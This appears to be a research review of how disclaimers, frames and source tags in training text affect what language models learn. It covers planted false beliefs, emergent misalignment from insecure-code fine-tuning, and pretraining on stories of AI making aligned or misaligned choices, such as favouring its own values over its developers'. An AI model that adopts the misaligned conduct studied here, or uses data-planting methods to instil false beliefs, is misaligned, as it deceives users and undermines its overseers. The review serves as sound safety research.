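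When the researchers showed the model these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily spotted the disclaimers and recognised the documents as false. So a large model could understand the disclaimers and still learn the claim as if they were absent. This is the clearest known case of a model recognising an author's stance without that stance affecting what it learns, and the model was more than twenty times the size of Enkhbayar's.

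The egregious claims may have been different because pretraining had already given the model strong reasons to reject them. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to a false claim before training predicted fairly well how successfully training could instill it. A disclaimer may do little more than add to doubts the model already has. If so, disclaimers would help least with false claims that sound true, where readers need them most.

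Penman ran a similar test on Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Two more sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects, with a few short documents on each. Each document had disclaimers before and after it stating that its contents were entirely untrue. Other language models then judged whether each of the trained model's answers treated the claim as false.

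| Claims | Plain documents | Documents with disclaimers | Plain documents with edited gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| The invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The disclaimers improved the result in only one row, by 5 points. The dentist result was worse with disclaimers than without, though the figure for plain documents has a margin of error of 20 points either way. Some of the remaining answers were incoherent and so were not signs of belief, but the disclaimers still clearly did not work.

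Penman took the Sheeran and dentist documents from a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, who named the effect *negation neglect*. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues also found it for conduct. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden misbehaved nearly as often as one fine-tuned on the same demonstrations without labels. Enkhbayar's result is therefore unlikely to be specific to computer code.

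### Disclaimers and model size

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of model size only on documents without disclaimers. They planted six of their false facts in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On open questions about the fact, larger models expressed about as much belief as smaller ones, and most models were already near the maximum. Belief grew with size on two harder tests: a multiple-choice question, and a task where the model had to pick the more likely of two full descriptions, one of the true version and one of the false.

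Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data. They developed their method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which showed the strongest belief, so part of the trend could come from the method suiting that model. But belief also rose with size in other model families, and the largest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models took up the false facts more strongly than the smaller versions did.

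E, the rate after endorsed text, stays flat or rises with model size, as the second view predicts. The leakage share can't be calculated from E alone, because it also depends on C, the rate after condemned text, at each size. Slocum and colleagues tested disclaimers and a range of models, but did not test disclaimers across that range.

In separate studies, warnings failed in a model with 3 billion parameters, and disclaimers failed in models with 8 billion and 70 billion, at least for claims that were not absurd. These results are rough evidence that size alone does not make models sensitive to warnings and disclaimers, since some sign of that sensitivity should have appeared by 70 billion parameters.

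The 70-billion-parameter model believed egregious claims less when they carried a disclaimer, but Penman's 8-billion-parameter model accepted the claim that Sheeran won a gold medal as readily with disclaimers as without, although Penman calls that claim outlandish. This could mean that sensitivity begins with the claims that are easiest to doubt and grows with size. But the two studies used different claims, numbers of documents and tests, and a claim about a singer's athletic career may be easier to accept than a new law of gravity.

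### What gradient editing implies about capacity

Penman's remedy is good evidence against the idea that disclaimers fail because a small model lacks the capacity to store a claim together with its status as fiction.

Penman fine-tuned only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. The remedy is an add-on used only while the adapter is being trained. For each token of a document, it calculates a correction from the internal state that reaches the adapter, the gradient that would change the adapter, and what the adapter already contributes. It then adds the correction to the gradient. Penman removes the add-on after training, leaving an ordinary adapter.

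Penman first used practice adapters to train the add-on, with the penalties described earlier. Training took about 190 GPU-hours. Penman then froze the add-on and applied it to new documents that carried no disclaimer. The last column of the table above shows the results.

The base model, adapter size and documents were the same as in the column for plain documents, and only the updates differed. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore has enough capacity to learn a claim and remember that it is fictional, so the disclaimers must have failed for another reason, most likely the missing penalty in the next-token loss.

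A second version of the add-on taught the model that the documents were test material planted by Redwood Research. The model mentioned this origin in 79% of the answers in which it rejected the claims about the dentist, and in 10% of those in which it rejected the claims about Sheeran. Many of the Sheeran questions did not raise the claim. The model never mentioned the origin when asked neutral questions, whereas Enkhbayar's model attached its warning to every program. Penman's model seems to have learned the planted origin as a fact about particular claims, which is much closer to learning an author's stance.

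Enkhbayar also had more success changing the training than changing the text. Switching off four features linked to insecure code while the model was answering left the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same features switched off reduced it to 0%, but also modestly reduced general coding ability.

An 8-billion-parameter model can hold a frame, but larger models might still learn to do so more easily. Penman reports Mayne and colleagues' finding that a solution that respects the frame exists but is unstable, so continued fine-tuning eventually moves the model away from it. A larger model might stay near that solution for longer, or might be just as unstable. Penman lists larger models as an open question, along with training a whole model instead of an adapter. The add-on also stopped working when fine-tuning changed the adapter in smaller steps than those used in rehearsal, so it may not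 transfer easily to other kinds of training.

### When a frame did hold back a false claim

Slocum and colleagues found one frame that completely stopped a model from adopting false facts. They fine-tuned the model on conversations rather than documents, and began each one by describing a story, stating that it was false and instructing the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this instruction after training, the model no longer expressed the false belief.

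Only conversations with an instruction to pretend prevented belief in every claim. Two further variations were less effective. Disclaimers in conversations, without that instruction, reduced belief only in the egregious claims. An instruction to pretend at the top of documents reduced belief a good deal but did not prevent it for every claim.

Slocum and colleagues think that training in this case changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual, truthful behavior. Andreas's and Joshi's work is consistent with this, because it suggests that a model can store a claim as something a certain kind of speaker would say. In Slocum's conversations, the instruction gave the model a role that explained the false statements, while the disclaimers only labeled them as false.

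The false story in the prompt also made the answers easy to predict, which may have limited what the model learned from them, as in the earlier experiment with Spanish answers. But the longer disclaimer also summarised the false story, and the model still learned the claims, so making text predictable may reduce learning without being enough to prevent it.

### Frames that stop a habit from spreading

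Frames have also been effective against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes hostile in general. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and Tan and colleagues report that other groups, including Turner and colleagues, then produced it with other narrow datasets.

Betley and colleagues' study included a control that is unusually close to an ideal test of frames. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces examples from it. In the original dataset, a user asks for a form where people can enter a short biography, a location and a website, and the assistant supplies an insecure one. In the educational version, the assistant supplies identical code, but the user explains that they are testing a security scanner, asks for detectable flaws, and says the vulnerabilities are intentional and for legitimate purposes.

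Tan and colleagues report that the educational context reduced the spread of hostility. The model had learned to predict the same insecure code with or without that context, so the difference must come from the request. A programmer who slips a flaw into a stranger's website is careless or malicious, unlike one who helps by supplying a flaw on request. The model behaved afterwards as if it had learned from training which kind of assistant it was.

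The educational frame protected the model's general behavior, but Tan and colleagues found that models trained with it still learned to write insecure code, and that some later instructions brought the hostility back. This explains most of the apparent conflict with Enkhbayar, who counted insecure programs, while Tan and colleagues' main results concern hostile answers to eight open questions unrelated to code. Together, the studies suggest that a frame does little to stop a model from learning to write insecure code but can change what else the model learns from it.

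Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt. With each of three datasets, the model still learned the narrow habit but showed much less general misbehaviour. One dataset contained insecure code, and another contained answers that cheated on the assigned task. The third contained only statements of odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it without the added sentence also made the model misbehave elsewhere.

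The dataset of odd tastes is useful because nothing in it is harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nevertheless takes the answers as evidence of ill will and changes its whole character to match. On that account, the instruction works by giving another explanation for the answers, so the model has less reason to change. If they are right, models infer something about the speaker's attitude from their training text, and this inference can affect their behavior more widely than the text's content does. This is the best support for the first view from fine-tuning experiments, although it concerns an assistant's attitude in a conversation, which may be easier to learn from than an author's attitude on a web page.

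The instruction also had to account for the fault. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's programs worked about as well as the one about malice. An almost identical instruction that described a model writing code for users, without mentioning errors, had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The model was therefore responding to the instruction's meaning and not simply to the presence of extra text.

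The effect doesn't seem to need the very largest models. Tan and colleagues replicated the emergent misalignment result in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. But OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, and a single Qwen model can't show a trend, so it remains unknown whether such a frame helps larger models more.

### Writing style and a larger model

Brazilek and Dunn's study of writing about animal welfare is the only one here that makes the same comparison of stance-like features on a small and a larger model. They wrote 1,000 pairs of passages, 100 for each of ten features of style. The passages in each pair describe the same scene but differ in one feature. In a pair that differs in certainty, one passage describes sensors that "conclusively confirmed" an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, and the other describes preliminary data that suggest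 its possible presence.

For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives the difference in how strongly the two copies preferred answers that favour animal welfare. A positive number means that the copy trained on text with the feature preferred those answers more strongly.

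| Feature of the text | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete description | −0.064 | −0.072 |
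| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The tenth feature, first-person writing, made no significant difference in either model. Nine of the ten effects had the same direction in both models, which suggests the pattern is not an accident of one model. In Brazilek and Dunn's summary, a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but from text that describes a scene it learns only the scene.

This resembles the difference between endorsed and reported text, but it tests frames imperfectly because the pairs change the passage itself instead of placing one passage in two frames. For severe harm they also change the facts, since the animal is bleeding in one version and resting quietly in the other. Certainty and hedging come closest to a frame, because they change how confidently the author describes the same scene. The study also cannot measure leakage, because none of the passages condemns a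 harmful claim.

Most passages weakened the smaller model's preference for animal welfare, so a positive number often means only that the preference fell less. The preference score was 0.774 before fine-tuning, 0.656 after fine-tuning on passages with emotion words and 0.485 after passages without them.

The five largest effects in the smaller model all shrank in the larger one, four of them by about three quarters or more. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that sensitivity to stance grows with size. Brazilek and Dunn attribute the result to the larger model's firmer existing views, which 100 short passages were barely enough to move.

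An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a small model starts with the equivalent of 100 passages for a position and 50 against, and a larger model with 1,000 for and 500 against. Both favour the position with a probability of 67%. After 50 more passages in favour, the small model reaches 75% and the larger one only 68%. After 5,000 more, the small model reaches 99% and the larger one 92%. The larger model could interpret every passage just as well and still shift much less when there are few passages.

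But this explanation doesn't fit all the results. A model with a firmer view should be less affected by every kind of text, yet severe harm, events happening now and concrete description had effects as large in the 7-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one. Hedging lost only a third of its effect in the larger model while certainty lost nearly all of it, although the two features measure almost the same thing in opposite directions.

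Chance probably explains some of the shrinkage. The five largest of ten noisy measurements are likely to include some that chance inflated, and these would tend to shrink if measured again, even on the same model. The drop for certainty looks too big to be chance alone, but chance might fully explain the smaller drops.

The two models came from different companies and began with different preferences for animal welfare (0.774 for the smaller and 0.594 for the larger). Brazilek and Dunn also used the same fine-tuning settings for both, and settings that suit a model with 1 billion parameters may train one with 7 billion too lightly. Any of these could have produced the difference in results. With only one model of each size, we can't tell how much two models of the same size would have differed.

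Slocum and colleagues compared models within the same family, which gives better evidence about size, and found that larger models took up planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. They also used far more text, about 20 million tokens for each false fact, while Brazilek and Dunn's 100 passages total roughly 3,500 tokens. A larger model might well take up a claim after a few million tokens but not after a few thousand, so whether larger models appear more or less susceptible could depend on how much text the experimenter uses.

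## How models learn which sources to discount

Slocum and colleagues and Penman tested disclaimers that declared a claim false, but almost nothing else in the fine-tuning text contradicted the claim. Models do better when the training text also contains evidence about what a mark means. If statements with one mark keep conflicting with the rest of the text, a model can come to learn less from new statements with that mark. Researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because the model changes how it learns from later text, although the loss doesn't explicitly reward that change.

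Learning by stance needs something similar to implicit meta-learning, which appeared only above a certain model size in one experiment. That result is some of the best evidence that sensitivity to stance grows with model size.

### Teaching a model which tag to believe

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, gave 4,000 famous people random strings as aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They wrote six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality, using the alias instead of the name. They also wrote definitions linking an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about words like "define".

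They then fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, one tag appeared only on definitions that agreed with the questions, and the other only on definitions that disagreed. In the second, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other, but on no questions.

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Questions and answers in training |
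|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | xyz was a queen and lived in Egypt |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | abc was a king and lived in the UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

The definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its parameters. In the first stage, each tag appeared on definitions of 1,000 people. The second stage used 400 new people for each tag, and the researchers held out another 400 whose aliases the model never saw. All second-stage definitions agreed with the test questions, so the two groups differed only in their tags.

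After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. For example, it might correctly say that bgn was a scientist but guess that qwe was a king because the first stage had included a lot of royalty. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groups of people, and describe the difference as small but statistically significant.

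The design provides all three rates needed for the leakage share. E is the accuracy on aliases with the reliable tag, C the accuracy on aliases with the unreliable tag, and N the accuracy on aliases the model never saw. The small gap between E and C means that the model learned most of the content despite the unreliable tag, unless it learned little from the definitions even with the reliable tag.

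The first stage shows leakage directly. The model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition, even though the false definitions carried the unreliable tag and five training questions about each alias contradicted them.

The tag also didn't stop the model from memorising the definitions, since its training loss was essentially the same with either tag. The tag did change how much a definition affected the model's answers in other documents, which is close to the distinction between knowing a claim and tending to make it. The difference between tags was larger when the researchers simply asked for the name that an alias stood for.

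### What kind of tag works

The effect doesn't require a perfectly reliable tag, but it weakened as the tags became less reliable. When both tags were right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the tags were 95% predictive, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence. It took in false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though its training questions showed which definitions were true. A model could therefore readily learn the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always right.

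The effect also depended on word order and was clearest when the tag came before the person's name. When the tag came last, it made no significant difference to the question about names and had a weaker effect on the other questions. This fits the earlier point that a model reading from left to right processes a claim before any condemnation that follows it. Most orders that put the person before the alias also failed, much as Grosse and colleagues' training sentences about a fictional president lost their influence when the name came first.

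Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried a tag that the model had not seen in the first stage. On one test, the model learned more from definitions with this new tag than from those with the reliable one. If the first stage had mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, it should have learned about equally well from both. It isn't clear why it learned more with the new tag.

They also skipped the first stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on names, but not when tested on attributes such as the country where the person lived. So although it had learned the meaning of "not" in pretraining, it applied that meaning only partly when learning new facts.

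Models also have trouble with negation in prompts. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of the time were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models still gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

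### Does the effect grow with size?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia models of several sizes. The effect first appeared at about 1 billion parameters and grew with size. All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so differences in pretraining data can't explain the trend. Among the experiments described so far, this is the clearest case of larger models being more sensitive to a mark in their training text.

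However, the task favours larger models because, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, it depends on facts that smaller models may not know, such as that Socrates didn't live in the UK. A model that doesn't know this can't tell from the questions that the definition of abc is false, so it can't learn which tag is unreliable. A model also needs such facts to use a true definition at test time, since knowing that bgn is Darwin helps only if it knows what Darwin did.

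Their other experiments suggest that the threshold depends on the task.

| Model | Task | Effect of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, several sizes | Famous people | Appears at about 1 billion parameters, then grows |
| GPT-Neo, several sizes | Famous people | Larger models only |
| GPT-Neo, several sizes | Books, films and other works (harder) | Largest model only |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Famous people | Present |
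| T5, 3 billion parameters | Both | Mixed, and absent in one test |
| Small language model trained from scratch, 19 million parameters (not counting its vocabulary) | Numbers in lists | Weak but statistically clear |
| Image network, 28.6 million parameters | Grids of digits | Strong with enough aliases |

Among the GPT-Neo models, the threshold was higher for the harder questions. A general ability to learn from tags shouldn't by itself make the threshold vary by subject, so it probably depends on something else too.

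The last two models needed no knowledge of the world. In the task with numbers, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether that number appeared in a list of eight. The researchers trained a very small language model on this from scratch, and over 50 runs it learned slightly more from new definitions with the reliable tag. When they gave it more than 12 questions per alias, it could reach 99% accuracy, but the definitions stopped making any difference because the questions alone had taught it enough.

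In the image task, each alias was a grid of handwritten digits that stood for a grid of letters, and the tag was a row of black and white squares. Once the data contained at least 50 aliases, the network did much better on new aliases with the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable one, and the difference grew with the number of aliases. A network with fewer than 30 million parameters can therefore learn to discount a source when other data show how reliable that source is.

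These results weaken the case that size itself enables models to discount sources. But size may still matter in real pretraining. A model learns that a website is unreliable only if it can detect conflicts between the website's claims and other text, and a model with more knowledge will detect more of them. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar relationship in prompts. Across 65 model-dataset pairs, models that could answer more questions before seeing outside claims were also better at accepting good claims and rejecting bad ones (a correlation of 0.58).

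Another weakness of the size trend is that the gap between the tags could grow simply because larger models learn more from every definition, whichever tag it carries, as in case B in the first section.

### Gradient alignment

Under the formula in the objective section, training on a text changes an answer by roughly η × (g_text · g_answer). One explanation is that the first stage may have made the gradients of reliable definitions point in nearly the same direction as the gradients of answers about the same alias. Each later step on such a definition would then improve those answers more.

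Small differences in gradient direction add up over many training steps. If all the gradients have equal length and each of ten steps makes a definition 2.7 times as likely, the ten steps together would make the answer 2.7 times as likely when the cosine between the definition's gradient and the answer's is 0.10, but only 1.65 times as likely when it is 0.05.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the idea on models that had finished the first stage but not started the second. For each new alias, they measured the cosine between the gradient of its definition and the gradients of its questions, then averaged over questions and people. The average was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so even before training on any of the definitions, the models were in a state where they would learn more from those ones. In the earlier formula for leakage, the frame had changed c, the overlap between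 contexts.

It is less clear why training should produce this. Aligning true definitions with their questions does less harm to the first-stage loss than aligning false ones. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, also has a slight built-in preference for parameters at which the gradients of different batches are close together. For two gradients a and b,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 (a · b),

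so bringing them closer increases their product if their lengths stay the same.

For the second-stage aliases, though, gradients were longer for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. The squared distance between definitions and questions was no smaller for the reliable tag, and possibly larger. This is awkward for the explanation, since the method is supposed to reduce that distance. For the first-stage aliases, the distance, the product and the cosine all supported the same conclusion.

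The preference should also weaken as batches get larger, because it comes from differences between batches. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it did weaken with larger batches, and it effectively disappeared when a batch held nearly all the training data. But the model's accuracy also fell on every group of aliases, so the preference may have disappeared just because the model was trained less well. The preference also tended to weaken with larger batches in the 1-billion-parameter model, although the trend may reverse at a batch of 32 documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but leave open what causes it.

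### Selective retrieval

Alternatively, the model may store all the definitions but learn to look up only the reliable ones. In the first stage, looking up a definition helps it answer the questions only if the definition is reliable. If the model stores new definitions alongside old ones with the same tag, it would later ignore the new unreliable ones too.

To test whether the model recalls the tag and then decides whether to use the definition, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state while it answered a question, to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. The classifiers succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but failed with the standard word order, even though the tag still affected the answers. The model is therefore unlikely to be working this way. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable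 sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov calls the hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated". A narrower version is still possible, in which the model searches only the place where it stores reliable definitions and otherwise retrieves noise.

The difference matters for harmful text, because the right prompt might recover content that a model stores but doesn't normally retrieve. If the tag instead weakens the link between a definition and other contexts during training, less would carry over to ordinary questions. A prompt that repeated the tag and alias would probably still produce the name.

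A simpler explanation is that the model learned to read the two tags as something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov objects that this would explain how the model interprets a definition in its prompt, but not why its updates on new definitions would change.

### Sources with names

Random tags don't resemble the signs of reliability in real text, and the researchers list the artificial data as a limitation. Berglund and colleagues used slightly more natural cues: two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning text also included an unattributed description that matched one source. They then asked GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to describe the other 20.

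| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it 92% of the time. A model that only copied the proportions in its training text would have followed it 75% of the time, so this model had learned something closer to a rule to repeat that source. The experiment measured only whether the model recalled the right description. Early attempts to get it to act on the reliable source's descriptions were inconclusive, and Berglund and colleagues tested the effect of reliability at only one model size.

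An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2024, shows that marking useful text can also help a model ignore junk. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was useful biographies that appeared 100 times each, and the rest was junk about so many other people that few of them appeared twice. The junk cut the useful knowledge the models stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, and when each useful biography appeared 300 times, the token removed the loss entirely.

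The researchers compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org, and stress that the models learned its value on their own. The main experiments used models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, further evidence that learning to favour a source doesn't require a large model. But "useful" information here meant only information that came up often. A conspiracy theory repeated on thousands of websites would also qualify, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misconceptions could make poor sources look consistent.

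The closest test on natural-looking documents comes from Slocum and colleagues, who varied how credible their synthetic documents about false facts seemed. Credibility didn't strongly affect how much their 70-billion-parameter model believed the facts, although documents written in layman's terms produced somewhat less belief. This is evidence against a large effect in real text, but an effect would have been hard to detect in this test. The model usually trained on 40,000 documents per fact, enough to persuade it even if it discounted them. In Krasheninnikov's second stage, by contrast, each alias had one definition, which the model saw ten times.

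Recent models also have trouble weighing sources in the prompt. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* reports that they respond more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy test for language models, finds that recent models struggle with its fairly simple tasks. The paper notes that training seldom shows a model several documents on the same subject together. Krasheninnikov's model learned which tag to discount from documents it saw separately, so seeing them together isn't essential, but it could make the learning easier.

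### From unreliable to condemned

Some phrases that condemn a claim resemble a tag that marks unreliable text. For example, driving manuals and crash reports contradict the claim in "It is a myth that three beers won't affect your driving." A model that has seen many contradicted claims after "It is a myth that" could learn to absorb less from the next claim that follows the phrase.

Moral disapproval works differently when the content is accurate. The school newsletter's recipe for green slime is correct, and a craft book would confirm it. Newspapers that condemn a dangerous practice may describe it more accurately than forums that celebrate it. Implicit meta-learning could lead a model to learn more from the condemning text, because the model responds to how well a text predicts other text, regardless of whether its author approves of the practice.

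For disapproval to work as a tag, other documents would have to show that condemned content is a poor guide to what a speaker in the model's later role would say or do. There may be no such documents for an obscure harm, as with the contrary documents discussed earlier. The model would also have to recognize different wordings of condemnation as the same sign. Krasheninnikov's tags were identical strings, and the difference between them shrank as they became less predictive. Finally, the model would have to apply a lesson about facts to its own conduct, and Berglund and colleagues' inconclusive attempts suggest that this is difficult.

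Developers could train for the effect directly. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes training a model so that later fine-tuning on a passage works more like putting the passage in its prompt. In one example, the trained model answered a question correctly after fine-tuning on the relevant passage, while the ordinary model still got it wrong. In another, the trained model was already correct before it saw the passage, so some of the gain did not come from the passage. If such training also included condemned passages, a condemnation that the model reads correctly in a prompt might also affect what it learns from fine-tuning, much as it did with Penman's gradient editing.

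If models learn which sources to discount through implicit meta-learning, they should discount condemnations better late in training, after they have learned what condemning frames predict. The objective view predicts the opposite, that late condemnations leak more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found about the same effect when they mixed both stages together, but their model went through the data 20 times, so it would have seen most definitions again after learning what the tags meant. The order could matter more in pretraining, where models usually see a web page only once or a few times.

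## Framed, rewritten and planted text in pretraining

Pretraining text mixes condemned claims with documents that contradict them, so frames could work better there than they did in most fine-tuning experiments.

Researchers have changed pretraining text by adding documents about how AI systems behave, rewriting harmful web pages, and adding or removing toxic posts. These studies each used models of one size, so they can show whether the presentation of harmful text matters in pretraining, but not whether it matters more in larger models. The studies that compared sizes planted claims or filtered out a topic, and none varied how the text was framed.

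### Documents about what an AI chose

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model learns to act like the AI systems described in its training text. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage they call midtraining. For some models they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. In one set the AI takes the aligned action, meaning the one its developers intend, and in the other it takes the misaligned action.

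They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the goals its developers specified or to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues had synthetic documents written for the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, but none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

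| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text, plus misaligned choices | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text, plus aligned choices | 9% | 6% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text without discussion of AI, plus aligned choices | 4% | 4% |

The aligned documents include the AI's reasons for avoiding the misaligned action. Tice and colleagues report that many also show the AI considering that action before deciding against it, but they don't report how many. Even so, adding these documents to text without discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 31% to 4%. If that text serves as the control, leakage is −27 points. The action the AI chose clearly affected the model's answers more than the action the documents only mentioned.

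Disclaimers on false documents had almost no such effect in fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a disclaimer rejects a claim without replacing it, whereas an aligned document also describes the AI doing something else. Learning to predict that document therefore trains the model on the better action, in a situation much like the one in the test.

Comparing the two sets of documents isn't a strict test of stance, because the AI they describe behaves differently in each. The author's attitude is also hard to isolate, because a news article that condemns an AI for deceiving its developers could still count as a misaligned document.

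The misaligned documents had a much weaker effect, with a rise of 6 points on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Ordinary web text may already contain enough stories of dangerous AI that another 1% adds little. Results from filtered text support this explanation. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to remove discussion of AI, along with unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the model trained without that text gave fewer misaligned answers on both sets of questions.

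Much of the writing about dangerous AI warns against it. If these warnings account for some of the difference between 45% and 31%, then pretraining on them encouraged the behaviour they warned against. That would fit Grosse and colleagues' finding that an article about the dangers of powerful AI made an assistant's power-seeking reply more likely. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings contributed.

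In one version, Tice and colleagues added public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned answers much less than the synthetic documents did, even though they supplied more tokens (about 880 million, compared with roughly 500 million). Tice and colleagues suggest that stories use many of their tokens on plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may struggle to apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes choices. The stories also covered different situations from the test questions, so the weak result doesn't show that models learn less from a text because it is fiction.

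Some of the effect survived assistant training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on aligned choices gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on misaligned choices also did better than the ordinary one after assistant training. One explanation Tice and colleagues offer is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target.

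Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat runs with different random seeds. They say the effect of model size on such interventions is unknown.

### Rewriting harmful web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed harmful pages already in the corpus rather than adding new documents about an AI's choices. Classifiers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, and a language model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, adding explanations of why the content was sensitive or risky. The rewritten text totaled about 100 billion tokens in a dozen styles, including podcasts and classroom lectures.

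One original page was a gallery caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and connects them to racism. The rewrite explicitly condemns the murders, which the caption had reported without endorsing or condemning.

Maini and colleagues turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these refusals into educational articles, which they call moral education. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on successive combinations of this material, then trained each one as an assistant with some safety examples.

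At that point all the models refused almost every harmful request. The differences appeared after further fine-tuning on ordinary maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
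| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% |

Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with harmless text alone, but by only 5.2 points compared with raw web text. Refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points. Moral education lowered it by less than refusals did, although Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest gain. Their chart shows a drop of 2.1 points, while their text gives a final rate of 20.0%, which would make the drop 5.1 points.

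It's also unclear how much of the gain from rewriting came from the frame. Maini and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to make each sentence safe when read alone, so this removed harmful words as well as adding disapproval. A control with neutral paraphrases of the same pages would have separated the two changes. The rewritten pages probably contain little harmful content for a model to learn, so they are useful to a developer but a poor test of whether a model discounts what an author condemns.

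In another part of the study, Maini and colleagues left harmful passages intact except for a special marker inserted at random points, about one for every twenty tokens. While the model wrote a reply, a program considered several possible continuations and discarded the half that made the marker most likely to come next. With this search, the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the maths fine-tuning fell to about 8%. It was about 30% for a model that first saw the marker during assistant training.

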